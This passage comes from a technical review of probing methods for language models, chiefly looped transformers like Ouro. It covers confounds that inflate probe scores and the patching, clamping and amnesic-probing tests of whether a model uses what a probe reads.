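
After one more loop, the next two entities matched the donor's chain in 81% to 98% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%, while the fourth hardly changed. For patches at loops 2 to 5, the final answer matched the donor's in 79% to 97% of cases. Changes of the same size along 199 random directions produced the donor's answer in 10% to 21% of cases. With patches at loops 1 to 4, the donor's answer almost never appeared before loop 5, which suggests the model computed the rest of the chain rather than copying a finished answer from the donor.

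Massoli and colleagues also tested whether the answer had changed because the donor reached its entity by a different route. They used donors that arrived at the same entity as the original through different relations and had the same relations left to follow. The model kept its original answer in 99.57% to 99.87% of cases, and in at least 98.3% when they replaced the whole state. This suggests that the model's answer depends on which entity it has reached at that point, rather than on how it got there. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for two-step questions, where models generalised well once they represented the same intermediate entity consistently across contexts.

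These patches are more specific than those on the ring because they change only the directions used by a probe. But they were made in only one trained model, and only on chains that had reached the most common point at each loop (51% to 97% of the chains tested at loops 2 to 5). The donor also had the same remaining relations as the recipient, so the expected result was the donor's own answer. Liang and colleagues did not require matching relations in tests on their re-read model. When they copied the state for one entity into another prompt, the model applied that prompt's next relation to the copied entity. This test resembles the ring test that mostly failed, but their prompts all relied on the same facts stored in the model's weights, whereas each ring prompt supplied its own links.

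### Readable, but in the wrong form for the next loop

The next loop may be unable to use an intermediate entity even when the entity can be read accurately from the state. In their carry model, Liang and colleagues copied the state for an entity to a later relation token, either just after the model computed the entity or several loops later. The output head still identified the entity from the older copy 96.9% of the time, but the score for the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the older state raised the score to 0.698. The same direction worked for other positions in the chain, so the states seem to contain a general signal of whether an entity is ready for use.

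*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a model that used two loops to answer two-step questions. The model was tested on entities whose facts it had memorised but never combined. When the output head was applied to the state after loop 1, it gave the correct intermediate entity a probability of essentially 1, yet only 8.3% of the final answers were right. Replacing about half of that state with the entity's ordinary input vector raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

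The block had stored the fact it needed on loop 2, since it recalled every fact when the prompt named the entity. But the block receives clean token vectors on loop 1 and its own output on loop 2, and that output had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with the entity's vector. A probe fitted to the states after loop 1 would not have revealed the failure.

### From small models to pretrained ones

These tasks make step-by-step computation unusually likely to show up. On the ring, and with relations that are permutations, the model has to keep all the possible intermediate values distinct because each leads to a different answer. Many tasks don't require this. Liang and colleagues trained models on the update

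new value = (old value × multiplier + 1) mod M

If the modulus M is 50 and the multiplier is 10, the old values 3 and 8 both give 31 after adding 1, so a model can treat them alike from the start. With this modulus, the re-read model answered correctly on inputs longer than those in training, even though many early values were only weakly readable. Steps missing from a probe plot may therefore be steps the model did not need to compute.

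The training data also help. Sesodia and colleagues trained on walks of every length, so each node on a long walk is also the correct answer to a shorter question about the same ring. They do not claim that a staircase would form without the shorter walks. Ordinary text rarely includes questions about every intermediate result of a calculation.

Ordinary wording can make the task much harder to learn. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained two models with Kohli and colleagues' design on the same kind of chain. One model saw a special token for each entity and relation, and the other saw English-like sentences. After learning two-step chains, the first model needed 70 more passes through the training data to learn three-step ones, and the second needed 13,055. On questions the models could not yet answer, a probe picked the right answer from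 40 options 10.2% of the time with special tokens and 5.6% with sentences. Choosing the most common answers would have scored 4.6% and 4.8%, respectively.

Lens studies of Huginn found little sign of such steps, and Merin mentions a public code repository with the same result for a reasoning version of Ouro-1.4B. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the choice of readout partly explains this. In their own models, the logit lens followed the walk in only one run for each number of loops, while linear probes read every node of a four-step walk in most runs. Huginn was also trained with a varying number of loops, so it may never have developed a fixed pace. Training probes to predict known intermediate values in Huginn would show whether the lens missed them.

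Training on a task can itself lead a model to use more layers for problems that need more steps. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained transformers on stories about family relationships that required different numbers of steps. They found limited evidence that the models used more layers for longer chains of relationships, and clearer evidence after fine-tuning on the task.

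Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on sentences about a letter passing from person to person, with up to four transfers. They then froze the model and trained a linear layer to adjust its states before loops 2 to 4. On 256 questions with eight transfers, the model answered none correctly without the linear layer and 251 with it. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads on loop 4 from the successful run into the failed one gave 248 correct answers. The layers of a large looped model can therefore support long chains after training on the task, but this does not show that the released model works through such chains on its own.

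## Confounds: what else a successful probe may be reading

A confound is a property that varies with the label, so a probe can predict the label from the confound instead of the property it is meant to detect. Control tasks with shuffled labels usually fail to detect confounds, because shuffling also breaks the link between the label and the confound. The control score falls to chance, so the real score looks sound even when the probe relies on the confound.

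### Copied inputs

In a word problem whose answer is a + b − c, a probe might recover a + b from the model's state even though the model never writes a + b. This doesn't establish that the model calculated the sum, because attention can copy a and b to the same token, and the probe may be adding the copies itself.

Merin ran the copied-digit test from the first section on three more models. In all four, the minimal-pair probe, which compares copies of a problem that differ in a single digit, identified that digit far better than the standard probe:

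| Model | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe | Best single-prompt probe with more data | Training questions for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | 5,249 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 | 0.31 | 45,249 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | 5,249 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 | 0.52 | 45,249 |

The standard probe fails because one digit changes the state only slightly. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies of a problem was 5% to 7% of the spread between different problems, and different problems also vary a lot along the directions that encode the digit. Subtracting the average of each problem's ten copies removes that variation. On prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as "What is 247 plus 580?", a standard probe identified the digits of both numbers with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy.

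Thresholds on probe accuracy can therefore mislead. Kudo and colleagues (2026) used a 90% threshold to decide when a model had worked out a value. When Merin repeated their test on Qwen2.5-7B, the probe identified a number printed in the question only 59% of the time at the last prompt token, although minimal pairs identified it every time. Applying the 90% threshold would lead to the wrong conclusion that the number was no longer in the model's state.

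Successful probes are also weaker evidence of a calculation because they may be reading copies of tokens in the prompt. Merin added irrelevant sentences to the problems, such as "Unrelated fact: a nearby park has 43 red benches." At the last prompt token of Ouro-1.4B, minimal-pair probes identified the number's last digit with 0.96 to 1.00 accuracy and the colour with 0.99 to 1.00. Changing the number almost never changed the first token of Ouro's answer, so these probes weren't reading an answer in progress. Probes could recover every token that Merin varied, so the inputs to a calculation will probably be in the state whether or not the model has done the calculation.

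### The copy ceiling

A linear probe can compute some labels from copies of the inputs alone. Let a and b be the last digits of two numbers. Their sum is at least 10 exactly when a + b − 9.5 is positive, so a linear probe for this label would score 100% on a state that held only the two digits.

The remainder of a + b after division by 5 is much harder for a linear probe to decode. Knowing only a or only b leaves all five remainders equally likely. A linear probe on the copies can only add a contribution from a to a contribution from b, so logistic regression does no better than chance (20%).

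Merin trains a probe on only the input digits and calls its accuracy the copy ceiling. Each digit is encoded as ten numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so the probe can use any function of a single digit. Merin then scores a label by subtracting the ceiling from the accuracy of a probe on the real states. With a ceiling of 0.20 and an accuracy of 0.41, the score is 0.21. This is the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, with the inputs as the baseline.

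Merin used remainders after division by 5 as labels, rather than last digits, because a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd. A state that contained a − b would therefore make the last digit of a + b easier to guess, but not its remainder after division by 5.

### Swapping the operation

An excess over the copy ceiling shows that the model has combined a and b, but not that it has added them. A layer that mixes two numbers nonlinearly can make many combinations readable at once. When Merin gave Ouro-1.4B plain additions, the probe for a + b exceeded its copy ceiling by 0.372 just before the answer, but the probe for a − b, which the task did not require, exceeded its ceiling by 0.463.

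Merin therefore wrote each word problem in two versions. In one, Maya has 37 stickers and a friend gives her 24 more. The last digits are 7 and 4, so a + b is 11, with remainder 1. In the other, the friend takes 24, so a − b is 3, with remainder 3. In both versions Maya then uses some of her stickers, so neither a + b nor a − b is the answer. The probes read the state at the answer's tens digit, just before Ouro-1.4B writes the last digit. After loop 4, the excess over the copy ceiling was:

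| Problem | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| The friend gives stickers | 0.207 | 0.082 |
| The friend takes stickers | 0.078 | 0.267 |

The form the problem needs leads by about 0.12 in one version and 0.19 in the other, an average of 0.157. A fixed preference for differences would lower one lead and raise the other by the same amount, so it cancels out of the average. If mixing made both forms equally readable in both versions, the average would be zero.

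The average lead of 0.157 is only slightly higher than what Merin obtained from artificial states with no separate term for a + b or a − b. Those states held the input digits, the answer and a random mixture of them, and their lead reached up to 0.14. The test also failed on a case where it should have succeeded, giving an average lead of only 0.017 one token before Qwen2.5-7B writes the result of a simple sum. Probes there could read even random functions of the two digits with an accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00, so the right function could score barely any higher.

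Merin replaced accuracy with shares of variance. The new test removes the copies and the answer from the states, then measures how much of the remaining variation each label explains. In Ouro-1.4B, when the friend gave stickers, a + b explained 0.6% and a − b explained 0.4%. When the friend took them, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. The needed form (a + b for giving, a − b for taking) therefore led by an average of 0.45 percentage points. Dividing that lead by the needed form's average share, 0.7%, gives about 0.64 (0.63 with unrounded figures). Artificial mixtures reached at most 0.19, and Merin had set the threshold at 0.30.

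A small part of Ouro's state does follow the operation, but this doesn't prove that the model computed a + b on the way to its answer. Since a + b equals the answer plus c, a state containing the answer with a copy of c added back would give the same result. In small transformers trained from scratch, the new test was also positive at tokens where the model did not use the value, so a positive result is evidence only that the value is present.

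### Question difficulty

Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a probe that predicts whether an answer will be right can do well just by detecting hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tested this on Ouro-RLTT with 599 logic questions and four answers to each. Each question lists facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, taken only from answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it had written.

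But prompt length and the number of proof steps, both known before the model writes anything, gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin then ran 1,164 new questions, all with long proofs. Adding hidden states to token confidence raised AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, the gain fell to 0.053 (interval −0.006 to 0.109). One of these facts was the correct option, which would be unknown for a new question, so this baseline is stricter than any a monitor could use in practice.

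The probe scored 0.740 (interval 0.64 to 0.83) on 73 held-out pairs of answers to the same question, so it was detecting something besides difficulty. It may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too soon. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its text than the right one did, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. On GSM8K it chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs, which is compatible with guessing.

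Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how far difficulty can carry a score:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. For example, an easy question might have nine right answers and one wrong, and a hard question one right and nine wrong. A probe that detects only the question gives every answer to the easy question the same high score and every answer to the hard question the same low score. Of the 100 right–wrong pairs, 18 are within a question (λ = 0.18), and the probe ties on all of them. It ranks the right answer higher in 81 of the other 82. Its AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, although it can't separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

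When a study collects one answer per question, λ is zero, and the score never compares two answers to the same question. On 192,000 answers from the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning model, Bulut found that an estimate of difficulty that ignored the reasoning text reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens. It scored 0.849 across questions and 0.496 among answers to the same question.

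*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found similarly small gains over difficulty in untied models. Its hidden-state probe for correct answers beat prompt features and a rough difficulty category by at most three percentage points.

A probe for difficulty may instead be reading a state's position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the control probes used labels shuffled within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, so position explained only part of their success.

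### The model's own confidence

A probe on a middle layer may also recover the model's confidence in its output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a model's loss on each next token. In GPT-2, the probe's score correlated with the loss at 0.514. The correlation fell to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the top token and the size of the state. Across 14 models, the same controls removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation.

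This correction uses a partial correlation. For a probe score P, a loss L and a single confidence measure C, it is

r(P, L | C) = (r_PL − r_PC r_LC) / √((1 − r_PC²)(1 − r_LC²))

If the probe's output and the loss have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence, their partial correlation controlling for confidence is (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64, or about 0.22, so confidence accounts for more than half of the apparent signal. Carmichael calculates the partial correlation on ranks rather than raw values.

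Confidence also takes little compute to obtain and can match or outperform the probe at detecting errors. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), confidence detected errors better than the best probe in six of seven models with more than 410 million weights. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared attempts at the same programming problem. On the code model DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and confidence had 0.838. On Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence was ahead, 0.703 to 0.677.

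The choice of baseline matters too. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used probes to predict how sensitive a model would be to shortcuts in physics questions. The probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11, but it beat a classifier fitted to the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

Ouro can produce a confidence value after every loop. A probe on loop 2 should therefore be compared with the confidence from loop 2, since the final confidence uses two more loops of computation.

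### The visible text

The text determines a frozen model's states, so a perfect reader of the text could match any probe. A text baseline therefore tests how easy the information is to get without the states, and the result depends heavily on the choice of reader.

On the first set of logic questions in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, reached 0.641, and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B reached only 0.552. But a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a transformer often used to classify text, reached 0.770. If TF-IDF or Qwen had been the only baseline, the hidden states would have seemed to hold information that was missing from the text.

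Even DeBERTa's result depended on how the texts were labelled. The probed model sometimes keeps writing after it answers and gives another answer. When Kirin labelled each text by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. On the second set, which used first answers throughout, the readers again did about as well as the probe. On pairs of answers to the same question, TF-IDF chose correctly 75% of the time and DeBERTa 72%, about the same as the probe.

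*Why2Speak* (2026) probed for a model's decision whether to intervene and compared the probes with a TF-IDF classifier that was given only the prompt. The probes did modestly better before the model had written its reasoning and much better afterwards, but the later result doesn't show whether a classifier given the written reasoning would have matched them. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed for the kind of reasoning step a model was taking, and gave its text classifiers the same passages of reasoning as its probes. The probes did better overall in all three models, but a word-count classifier was slightly better at identifying steps that break a problem into parts, because models introduce those steps with stock phrases.

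Even two answers to the same question can differ in style, so Miglani and colleagues also made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=. Their probe on DiffuCoder-7B still distinguished working programs from broken ones, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets. These scores are much lower than 0.842, though the programs were also different. Style can explain very little of the probe's success on these sets.

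### Answers already in the text

Earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* cut each text at the line announcing the final answer and described the result as a prediction made before the answer. But models often state their conclusion while reasoning and then repeat it on that line. Kirin checked 1,557 answers to logic questions and found that 56% stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could have been checking an answer already in the text. In other texts the cut came too early, because the model wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" line before it began to reason.

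On GSM8K, whether a solution was correct affected where its text ended. To keep the correct number out of the probe's input, Kirin cut each solution at the final-answer line or just before the correct number first appeared, whichever came first. If the correct answer is 18, a solution that reads "9 + 9 = 18, so she has 18 left" stops mid-equation, while one that reads "9 + 8 = 17, so she has 17 left" continues to the final-answer line. A probe could therefore predict correctness by detecting whether the text was interrupted, without detecting anything about the quality of the reasoning.

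To fix this, Kirin cut every answer after the same number of tokens, chosen without looking at the labels. It used 48 tokens, the longest of several candidate lengths at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, and excluded the answers that had. The program that detected conclusions missed one format, a bolded "Final Answer", and so failed to exclude 15 answers in the first set. Removing them changed the gain over token confidence from 0.243 to 0.253, so they had not produced the gain.

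Truncating the input in the wrong place can also hide a signal. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick which of two final replies to the same conversation a person had preferred. An earlier version kept only the first 384 tokens, which made 649 of 8,000 test pairs identical, mostly because the replies came after the limit. The probe gave each of these pairs a score of exactly zero, which the scoring rule counted as an error. Counting ties as half right raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Keeping the last 384 tokens instead restores the replies.

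### Related rows on both sides of a split

The first version of the same paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The probe's input was the difference between the states for the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference d with the label "preferred first" and its negative, −d, with the opposite label. A random split by row put one row in the training set and the other in the test set for many pairs. Because the probe had no constant term, if it learned to score d correctly in training, it would always score −d correctly in the test. Accuracy was 61.5% when the data were split by pair and the ends of the conversations were kept.

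Leakage can also push a score below chance. Another probe, which judged one reply at a time, scored 21.75%, where guessing would score 50%. For 74% of its test replies, the training data contained the other reply to the same conversation, which had the opposite label. A probe that had learned to associate that conversation with "rejected" would therefore also reject the preferred reply.

The first version presented the gap between the two probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but that evidence came from the leak. After Kirin split the data by pair, the single-reply probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly. When it ranked the replies within the same pairs the other probe was tested on, it scored 60.8%, less than a percentage point below the other probe.

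### The order of the answers

Kirin's first version also trained a small neural network to compare the two replies from their states on all four loops. The replies came in random order during training, but in testing the preferred reply always came first. The network scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% when the preferred reply came second.

Scoring each pair in both orders separates the effect of content from the effect of order. If s(A, B) is the score when A comes first, and a positive score means that the first reply wins, then

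content = ½ [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order = ½ [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

Let A be the preferred reply, with s(A, B) = 1.1 and s(B, A) = 1.5. The content part is −0.2, so the network slightly favours the wrong reply. The order part is 1.3, large enough that whichever reply comes first wins. A test that always puts the preferred reply first would therefore count this pair as correct. In the real network, the average order part was 1.26, and accuracy based on content alone was 64.7%.

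The first version included a check for this. Swapping the replies in 100 pairs largely reversed the pattern of scores, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged, so the check couldn't detect a constant preference for the first reply.

The bias also created a false peak in accuracy during training. With the preferred reply first, test accuracy rose from 83% after one pass through the data to 95% after two, then fell to 63% after five. The first version attributed the peak to a learning-rate schedule that stopped training at the right time. When the pairs were scored in both orders, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.3% with no peak. The linear probe on differences can't acquire this bias.

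### Baselines lost in compression

Comparing a combined probe with a baseline controls for a confound only if the combined probe can use the baseline's features. Kirin's earlier combined probe could not use the surface measurements because PCA had compressed them together with thousands of hidden coordinates.

The problem was visible in the results, where adding surface measurements to the hidden states left the AUROC unchanged at 0.763 on one set of logic questions and 0.782 on another. The reported gain was therefore only the difference between two separate probes, and it didn't show what the states add to the baseline.

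This mistake can hide a gain as well as distort one. On the 1,164 questions, the hidden states alone scored about 0.68, as did the baseline with question features. The combined probe reached 0.734 with the compression corrected.

| Confound | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied inputs | Probes also read irrelevant numbers, or combinations the task doesn't need | Subtract the copy ceiling, then swap the operation |
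| Question difficulty | High AUROC across questions, close to 0.5 within them | Compare answers to the same question and put question features in the baseline |
| The model's confidence | The correlation shrinks once confidence is held fixed | Partial correlation, or a fitted confidence baseline from the same loop |
| Visible text | A text classifier does as well | Try several readers, including a fine-tuned one |
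| An answer already stated | Conclusions appear before the cut | Cut early and exclude texts that already give an answer |
| A cut that depends on the label | Right and wrong texts end in different ways | Use the same cut for every text and choose it without labels |
| A cut that removes the difference | Identical inputs and scores of exactly zero | Keep the part that differs and count ties as half right |
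| Related rows in training and test data | Accuracy far too high, or well below chance | Split by source item and count the items that cross |
| Order of the answers | Accuracy collapses when the answers swap places | Score every pair in both orders |
| Baseline lost in compression | The combined probe scores the same as hidden states alone | Compress only the hidden states |

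## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A value can pass every check for probe capacity and confounds and still not affect what the model does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks, including LSTMs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison set of the same size contained both past and present tense. They trained probes to tell the two tenses apart. For one type of LSTM, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had trained only on the past tense and 82.9% accurate when it had trained on both, with chance at 50%.

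Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors, the two scores fell but stayed nearly equal, at 63.1% and 63.8%. In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Its accuracy fell as the LSTM's state got smaller, so a network with spare capacity may retain information the task doesn't require.

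Testing whether the model uses the information a probe reads requires changing the state and observing the output. Giulianelli and colleagues did this when they corrected an LSTM's record of whether the subject was singular or plural.

### Replacing a whole state

The least selective intervention is to patch the entire state at one token and layer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, copies that state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the model gives the second prompt's answer, something in the copied state affects the answer.

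Merin did this with the sentences about capitals, in which Qwen2.5-7B has to work out a country that the text never names. The effect of the patch depended on where it was made:

| Token | Patch after layer | Answer becomes the other country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 4 to 12 | 82–84% |
| Last token of the city's name | 20 | 58% |
| Last token of the city's name | 24 | 0% |
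| Last token of the prompt | up to 20 | 0–5% |
| Last token of the prompt | 24 | 100% |

At the last token of the prompt, the patch had almost no effect until the model had computed the capital, even though the country was readable at 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on. As a control, Merin also copied states at the city's name from other cities in the same country, and the answer stayed the same 99% of the time, so the patch was not just disrupting the model.

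A successful patch of this kind doesn't show which part of the state mattered. After layer 4, a simple readout at the city's name identified the country only 54% of the time, but the patch already worked on more than 80% of prompts. The copied state also encoded the city, so later layers could have derived the country from the city. Whole-state patches in the ring task had the same limitation.

### Replacing only the probed component

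A narrower patch replaces only the part of the state along the directions that carry the value, as Massoli and colleagues did for entities in a chain of facts. Merin finds these directions from the average state for each value (for example, each country). Merin's version, called a clamp, can repeat the replacement at several layers or loops so that later computation doesn't restore the old value.

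The clamp needs two comparisons. Replacing the same number of random directions shows how much this kind of change disturbs the model. Replacing the whole state shows whether changing the state at that point has any effect. Merin counts a value as used if the clamp's effect exceeds that of the random replacement by at least 10 percentage points and the interval for the difference is above zero. It counts the value as unused if the upper end of that interval is below 2 points, and as unresolved otherwise.

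Merin clamped 24 country directions at layers 8, 12 and 16 in prompts about 1,038 cities. Clamping them at the city's name made the model answer with the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole state did so in 85%, and clamping random directions never did. Replacing directions that encode the city name's own tokens also had no effect. When the new country component came from a prompt about a person born in that country, it still changed the answer 52% of the time, which is good evidence that the model uses the country itself at the city's name. Clamping at the last token of the prompt changed nothing.

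A clamp can mislead if its directions overlap with those of something else in the state. In one of Merin's arithmetic tasks, the prompt defines b as the sum or difference of two digits, and the model later writes b. At the end of that equation, the state contains copies of the input digits. Replacing b's directions there changed the b the model wrote in 30% of pairs, but in only 2% after Merin removed the overlap with the copied digit. Replacing the copied digit's directions alone changed b in 96% of pairs. The 30% result is therefore weak evidence that the model had already calculated b.

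*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a subtler problem, in which a patch works through a direction the model doesn't normally use. For example, a state (h₁, h₂, h₃) might always equal (x, 0, x), with an output of 2h₂ + h₃. The output is x, all of it from h₃. A probe that adds h₁ and h₂ also reads x perfectly, although h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is always zero.

Patching along the probe's direction, with x = 1 in the original prompt and x = 5 in the donor, changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the donor's answer, but only because the patch made h₂ nonzero, and h₂ plays no part in normal operation. To detect this, the paper suggests removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here h₁, and repeating the patch. The effect then disappears because h₂ is zero in both prompts. One can also check how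 much the states normally vary along the remaining part.

The whole-state control would not have detected this, because replacing the whole state also gives 5. It does detect cases where patching a subspace changes the answer but replacing the whole state at the same point does not.

### The unwritten sum in Ouro

Merin tested the same way whether Ouro-1.4B uses the small signal for a + b in word problems whose answer is a + b − c. Merin took pairs of problems with the same c but different sums and replaced nine directions at the answer's tens digit after loop 3. Replacing the directions for the answer produced the other problem's digit in 90% of pairs, and replacing those for a + b did so in 1.7%.

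By loop 3, however, the answer was already strongly readable, so it could have overridden a change to the sum it came from. When the state was patched after loop 1 instead, the later loops undid the change, and even the answer's directions worked in only 0.9% of pairs. Merin then clamped the state at the ends of loops 1, 2 and 3. With clamping, the answer's directions worked in 91% of pairs, those for a + b in about 4%, and random ones in 0.3%.

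The gain over random directions was 3.9 points (interval 2.7 to 5.1), which counts as unresolved under Merin's rule. Merin first classed a + b as unused because the directions for a − b, which these problems don't need, changed the answer more often than those for a + b. But the same kind of comparison often failed to detect a similar value in small transformers that certainly used one.

Some of the 4% may come from the answer rather than from a + b. When c is fixed, changing a + b also changes the answer, so the directions for a + b can carry information about both. In another test, Merin adjusted c so that both problems had the same answer, and the clamp's gain over random directions fell into the "unused" range.

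### Removing a property

Instead of replacing a value, a researcher can delete it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property with a series of linear probes. For a yes-or-no label, each step subtracts the part of the state that lies along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The earlier probe for plural nouns had weights (2, −1). Removing the probe's direction changes its two states from (1.0, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.9) to (0.36, 0.72) and (0.40, 0.80), which now get the same score from that probe. A new probe could still use the small difference between them, so the researchers train another probe, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common class. They then test the model on its usual task.

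Elazar and colleagues applied this to the final states of BERT, which predicted a word it had been shown with 94% accuracy. They also removed equal numbers of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
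| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could easily identify phrase starts, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Removing grammatical role, which had the lowest probe accuracy, caused the largest drop. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the size of the drop. The phrase-start result applies only to the final layer. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, removing phrase starts from layers 5 and 7 reduced accuracy somewhat.

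A second control gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If the removal deleted only the property, accuracy should recover. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so removing grammatical role had also deleted other information. That removal took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's state.

Later layers can also restore information that a linear method removes. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Those layers could have recovered the information from nonlinear traces or from other words. A looped model has even more chances to restore what was removed, as the failed patch after Ouro's first loop shows.

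### When removal deletes the wrong thing

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment. For two of the three properties tested, they found that removing random directions harmed word prediction more than removing the probe's directions. Accuracy fell to 14.6% when they removed the probe's directions for the 45 parts of speech, but to 4.9% when they removed the same number of random directions. By the test's rule, this result gives no evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

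They then tried methods that delete far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, which runs from the average of all other classes to the average of that class. LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the property. With 45 directions removed, accuracy fell to 65.4% using mean projection and 71.0% using LEACE, while removing random directions left it at about 94%. BERT's final step therefore seems to use parts of speech, but the original drop to 12.3% greatly exaggerated the effect.

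Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely partly on features correlated with a concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages those correlated features, and removing fewer directions doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a state (m, c) contains a task number m and a concept number c, and the model answers "yes" whenever m is positive, regardless of c. Because the two numbers are correlated in the probe's training data, the probe learns the weights 0.6 for m and 0.8 for c. Removing the probe's direction changes the state (1, 2) to (−0.32, 0.24), and the answer becomes "no". The same removal changes (1, −2) to (1.6, −1.2), and the answer stays "yes". The answer now depends on c, which the model didn't use before the removal.

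Kumar and colleagues tested concept removal on real text by training classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so that the classifiers would not use it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" or "never". Removing the concept eventually reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for removal. Under amnesic probing, this drop would wrongly count as evidence that the classifier used negation. The random-direction control does little to prevent this error because random directions rarely line up with the features the task needs. LEACE and mean projection have the same weakness, since any feature correlated with the concept also differs, on average, between the concept's classes.

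### Models that feed their states back

Coconut and CODI are language models that do some of their reasoning without words. Before it answers, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input several times instead of writing tokens. Researchers call these states latent thoughts. CODI also learns to match the states of a model that writes out its steps.

Earlier studies interpreted patterns in these thoughts as signs of reasoning. On a task that requires following links through a graph, Coconut's thoughts seemed to keep several possible nodes open and then narrow them to those leading to the target. In arithmetic, the logit lens decoded intermediate results from CODI's thoughts. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz et al., 2026) compared small GPT-2 versions of both with a control that had Coconut's training schedule but used fixed learned vectors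 in place of the fed-back states. The control showed the same narrowing on the graph task, and the lens decoded correct intermediate numbers from it more often than from CODI. Neither pattern therefore shows that the recurrence does the reasoning.

They then removed the thoughts at test time. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Graph task | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
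| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
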